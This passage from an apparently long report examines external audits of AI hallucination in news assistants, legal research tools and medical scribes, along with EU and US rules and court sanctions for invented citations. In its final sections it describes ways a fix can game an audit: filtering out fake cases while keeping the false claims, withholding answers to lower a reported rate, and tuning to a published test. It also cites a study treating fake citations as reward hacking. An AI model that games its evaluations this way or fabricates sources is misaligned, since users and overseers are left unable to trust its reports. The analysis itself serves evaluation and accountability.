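
Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini the average would have been about 34%, so the headline figure doesn't represent any of the four assistants well.

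The 45% is not a hallucination rate either, because it includes answers that name no source, which may be entirely true, and answers that lack context, which is closer to an omission. But an answer that credits a broadcaster with something it never reported contains an unsupported statement, even if the fact is right. The hallucination rate in this sample was therefore probably at least 20%, and no more than 45% if the journalists treated every hallucination as significant.

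The test conditions differed from ordinary use. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. Asking for a particular source gives an assistant more opportunities to misattribute information, but lifting the blocks gives it better material, and it is hard to know which effect was larger. Many of the 3,000 answers also responded to the same core questions, so they provide less evidence about news in general than answers to 3,000 separate questions would.

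The broadcasters were independent of the AI companies but had a stake in the results, because they compete with assistants for audiences and object to errors attributed to them. They also know best what they reported, so they are well qualified to judge whether an assistant misrepresented it. A panel without such a stake could regrade a sample of the answers to test for bias.

An earlier BBC study allows a rough comparison over time. In December 2024, BBC journalists put 100 questions to the same four assistants and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. In the 2025 round, 37% of the answers the BBC evaluated had significant problems. This is better evidence of improvement than the legal studies offer, because the same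 organisation judged the same products. But the questions had changed with the news, so easier questions could explain part of the difference.

The companies' public statements gave little indication of such results. Reuters, covering the 2025 study, noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously described hallucination as a problem they were trying to solve, and that Perplexity advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for its Deep Research mode. That figure came from SimpleQA, a test made up of short questions with fixed answers, and the journalists tested a different mode. Even if correct, it may therefore be a poor guide to how well Perplexity reports the news.

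The broadcasters also published a toolkit describing what a good answer to a news question looks like and which failures need fixing. A year later, Full Fact ran daily tests on a narrower set of questions about Britain and found the answers mostly reliable. The two groups covered different subjects and graded answers differently, so their results cannot be compared directly, but both found outdated answers and uneven attribution.

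### What the outsiders could see

| Study | Who tested | Access | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Academic researchers | Ordinary interface, with one product refused at first | 202 questions |
| Vals AI | A testing company with at least one participant as a customer | By agreement, with a right to withdraw | 200 questions |
| Ontario | The buyer, whose records the auditor then examined | Notes the vendors submitted | Two recordings |
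| Broadcasters | Journalists at 22 organisations | Free public versions | Over 3,000 answers |

The external audits' most useful findings concerned kinds of error that the vendors' claims did not cover, and none of these findings required access to a model's internals. LexisNexis advertised links to real cases, and the Stanford researchers checked whether those cases supported the answers. Ontario's vendors declared that their notes were comprehensive, but the evaluators found that most had missed part of a patient's mental health history. Perplexity cited a benchmark of short facts, and the journalists examined whether its answers represented their reporting fairly.

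Audits with more access to the products did not always produce more useful results. Vals AI could run every question several times and compare the products with practising lawyers, but only for vendors willing to have their scores published. The Stanford researchers had to paste in questions by hand, but theirs are the only results here that cover the market leaders. An evaluator that needs a vendor's permission to publish may therefore collect detailed results on the products least relevant to most buyers.

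All four studies lacked the information needed to estimate error rates in use. The Stanford researchers did not know what lawyers ask, and neither the broadcasters nor Ontario's evaluators drew a random sample of real conversations or visits. The vendors have much of this information, and Thomson Reuters could have made its 90% figure far more credible by publishing the mix of questions its customers ask and the accuracy for each type.

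The studies also examined only the tools' output, so they did not measure how many of the wrong citations a lawyer would have caught before filing, or how many of the wrong drugs a doctor would have corrected before signing the note. A hospital could compare drafts and signed notes with the recordings for a random sample of visits. That would show how often the scribe makes errors and how many of them remain in the patient's record.

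## Legal duties, and whether findings lead to correction

As of December 2026, hardly any law requires makers of AI scribes or legal research tools to measure how often their products hallucinate, or to fix the errors they find. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but the relevant ones do not apply yet and will not cover most of these tools. In the United States, the duties fall mainly on the professional who signs the document. Whether findings lead to correction, the sixth premise of the case for the safeguards, therefore depends largely on customers, courts and publicity.

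### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Companies that put a high-risk system on the market will have five duties that bear on hallucination:

| Duty | What the company must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Keep accuracy at an "appropriate" level throughout the system's life, and declare it in the instructions | The Act sets no number |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Record the design, tests and known limits before sale, and keep the file up to date | Regulators can demand the file, but customers can't |
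| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Make the system log events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months | Logs need not include the source material |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use | The company does its own monitoring |
| Correction (Article 20) | Immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Someone must first establish a breach |

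Article 20 turns the sixth premise into a legal duty. But if a system hallucinates in 3% of its outputs, a regulator can't easily show a breach until someone decides what level of accuracy is appropriate. Technical standards could help settle that level. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

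The missing standards are also one reason the duties were delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for a list of sensitive uses (Annex III) from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

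The delay left most of the requirements unchanged. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports the view that companies will have to log the same events, only later. The law firm Steptoe notes that the rules were loosened in one way, because the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first companies need it.

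Many professional uses fall outside the high-risk group altogether:

| Use | Status | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a judge research and interpret the law | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking job applicants, or scoring a person's credit | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Prioritising emergency patients | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnosis, if device law requires an outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
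| Drafting notes of a consultation | Usually outside, unless device law requires an outside assessment | – |
| Legal research for a law firm | Outside | – |
| Bookkeeping and tax work | Outside | – |

The same research product could thus be high-risk when a court buys it and unregulated when a law firm does, although the firm's errors may reach the same judge. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the part of a regulated product that can make its AI high-risk, by excluding systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. The definition depends on the purpose the vendor assigns to the system, and a vendor would probably describe a note-taking feature in those terms.

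A company can also exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system does only preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Even for most listed uses that remain high-risk, the company assesses its own compliance, so the Act will seldom lead to an external audit as defined earlier.

One set of duties, in force since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. This should help the vendor of an AI medical scribe, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to pass the information on to clinics.

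### US rules, professional duties and ISO certificates

In July 2024 NIST published a generative AI profile, a voluntary supplement to its guidance on managing AI risk. The profile lists "confabulation" among 12 risks and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. NIST's definition also includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. Farquhar and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. NIST suggests that organisations verify sources and citations before release and during use, but it sets no acceptable error rate and cannot fine organisations that ignore the profile.

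In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support and some software for patient records. A scribe that only drafts notes can therefore usually be sold without review by the Food and Drug Administration. Software that recommends a treatment can also be exempt if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. This exemption relies on doctors doing that review, but the average doctor in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed two-thirds of the planted errors.

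England's health service uses a different criterion. Under its April 2025 guidance, software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. This distinction seems better suited to the risk of hallucination, since a model has more opportunity to invent things when summarising than when transcribing.

The main guidance for US lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes its requirement that managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion interprets model rules, so it isn't binding until a state adopts the same view. Lawyers in federal court are already bound by Rule 11, under which anyone who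 signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis after reasonable inquiry. Buying a reputable product is no defence, and in the CoCounsel case of April 2026 the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Courts are adding to these duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which were fictional. None of this applies to the companies that make the tools. Consumer protection law can apply to them, as the Texas settlement with Pieces shows, but that case was about how the company advertised its error rate, not about the errors.

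A vendor may instead point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. The certificate covers the company's system for managing AI, including its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting failures. The certifier checks whether the company follows those procedures and may read its test records, but does not have to run the product. The standard sets no required level of accuracy, so a vendor whose AI scribe hallucinated in 10% of notes could still qualify if it had assessed and recorded the risk and decided that doctors' review was an adequate control.

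### Whether audited systems improve

The best-known evidence that audits lead to fixes comes from face analysis. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how often three companies' programs misjudged the sex of people in photographs. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first audit had not covered:

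| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved greatly within about 15 months, and all did better than Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit didn't test. This suggests that public naming helped, though nobody knows how Kairos and Amazon would have scored in 2017. The retest also used the same photographs, so we don't know how much of the improvement carried over to other faces.

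Results from New York City are less encouraging. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools to help select staff to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

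More important for the sixth premise, the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad audit result, only to publish it. A hospital that adopted the same rules for AI scribes could receive an accurate report every year and keep using a scribe that invents drug names.

Language products have had few comparable retests. AI assistants did better in the BBC's second round of tests than in its first, though on different questions. Results from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, went the other way. It tests leading chatbots with prompts about false claims in circulation:

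| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

The chatbots declined fewer questions, and their error rate on the questions they did answer rose from 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the reported increase therefore came from answering questions they would once have declined. The false claims used in the tests also changed from month to month and may have become harder, but a year of regular testing had clearly not brought the errors down. For most of that year NewsGuard published only combined scores for all the chatbots, so no company faced the embarrassment that IBM and Microsoft did.

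### Court penalties for invented citations

Courts have the longest record of what happens when people are punished for relying on hallucinated output. In Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief with at least six invented cases. The programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other professionals, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

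He was linking to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had started in April 2025. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The latest count is 2,334, from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November 2026.

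Most penalties are small. Vaquill analysed the 587 US entries that involved lawyers as of October 2026. About a fifth recorded a professional sanction and 27% recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Penalties also appear to have become less common per case. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, counts 97 monetary sanctions in 524 US cases from 2025, or 19%, but only 58 in 668 cases from the first seven months of 2026, or 9%. The drop may be because more of the recent cases involve people without lawyers, whom judges tend to treat leniently, or because the database records some outcomes late.

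Some courts go much further and ban or suspend lawyers. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports a ban over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes. In the United States, a court fined each of the lawyers in a June 2026 appeal $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

Rodriguez (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, reviews Rule 11 decisions and concludes that judges apply the rule inconsistently and that its penalties have not deterred lawyers. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The usage expert Bryan Garner argues that a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to skip checking citations again. Both views could be right, since a fined lawyer may become more careful while thousands of others never hear of the fine.

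The quarterly figures have recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools rather than penalties, and doesn't regard hallucination in court as a major problem.

### Why the count is not a rate

The number of cases in the database depends on four things:

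listed cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court catches and discusses × share that the database finds

Suppose that over a year the number of AI-assisted filings triples, the share containing invented material halves, and courts catch twice as large a share of the bad ones. The count of caught filings then triples (3 × ½ × 2), even though AI-assisted filings have become more reliable on average. The count would also triple if lawyers became three times as careless and nothing else changed, so it isn't enough on its own to tell the two cases apart.

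At least two of these factors have probably grown. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. Judges and opposing lawyers also have more reason to look for invented cases than they did in 2023.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because it would expect people to have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024 too. But the database lists court decisions. If nobody noticed an invented case in 2023, the judge wrote nothing about it, and no amount of searching for decisions will turn it up now.

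The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases from earlier years. The database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so about 250 cases from 2025 or earlier must have been added after that. Apart from those decided in the last few weeks of that December, these cases were added late. If cases from late 2026 are also added late, some of the fall will disappear. Errors may also have become harder to catch, for example if tools now misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them.

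According to Vaquill, the entries include warnings as well as sanctions, and people representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases. Social Science Space cautions that Charlotin has not openly documented how he collects the data. Outright mistakes seem rare, though, as an analyst at Stanford CIS (2025) checked 117 US entries and had to remove only three. Other trackers have different rules for which cases to include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases among its 100 British entries.

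Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports about 955 documented cases among some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This rate is a poor measure of AI's reliability, because the 40 million include many cases in which nobody used AI and the 955 leave out every fabrication that nobody caught. Clio also sells software to law firms, so it has an interest in a reassuring figure.

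Auditing references gives a better count of errors than relying on complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated, and finds that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

Someone could do the same for courts by drawing a random sample of filings each quarter and running every citation through a lookup service such as Free Law Project's. By the formula used earlier for drift, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the share of filings that cite an invented case would take about 4,700 filings in each period. Comparing courts that adopted verification rules with courts that did not would help to separate the effect of the rules from that of better models. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?*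 (2026) proposes that courts report all AI-related sanctions centrally. This would make the count more complete but would not provide the total number of filings, which is needed to calculate a rate.

### How a fix can fail

Some corrections remove the visible sign of an error but not the error itself. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, the case with the $110,204 penalty, lawyers deleted the invented cases from their brief but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) covers a case in which the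 corrected brief contained more fake cases.

A vendor can make the same mistake with software. If an audit finds invented citations, the vendor can add a filter that deletes any case missing from a database. The next audit will find no invented cases, but the claims that cited them may remain.

Another possibility is that the tool simply answers less. Take a legal tool with the results that Westlaw's had in 2024, and suppose its vendor makes it withhold 40% of its answers at random:

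| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| After | 25% | 55% | 20% | 44% |

The vendor could truthfully announce that hallucinations had fallen by 40%, even though the answers lawyers receive are just as likely to be wrong as before. Declining to answer is an improvement only if the answers the tool withholds are mostly wrong, in which case the figure in the last column also falls.

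Developers can tune a tool to the published test without cheating, because they naturally start with the failures an auditor has reported, and a patch for one overruled case may do nothing for the next. Withholding half of the questions, as the Stanford researchers did, lets an auditor measure how much of an improvement carries over to new questions. Suppose a tool gets 30% of each half wrong, and after an update gets 6% of the published half and 24% of the withheld half wrong. Customers can then expect an improvement of about 6 percentage points on new questions, not 24. With only 100 questions in each half, even those 6 points could easily be due to chance.

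A retest can also miss errors if its prompts differ from those that users write. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared how often models fabricated citations in several fields. With neutral prompts, law had the lowest rate, at about 18%, partly because many legal citations could not be checked and so did not count as fabricated. When the prompt included a cue to cite sources, the rate for law rose above that for academic subjects and came within a percentage point of that for medicine. A vendor that tested only neutral prompts might conclude that its legal tool needed repair the least, even though lawyers routinely ask for citations.

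Finally, a real improvement may not last. In the comparison of ChatGPT models mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to successive default models of the free version. About 25% of citations were hallucinated in the GPT-3.5 era and only 1.23% with the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, but 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also put more citations in each document, so GPT-5.1's drafts would contain more invented cases than the percentages alone suggest. A firm that had approved the tool in 2024 after a good audit would not have known about the change unless someone ran the prompts again.
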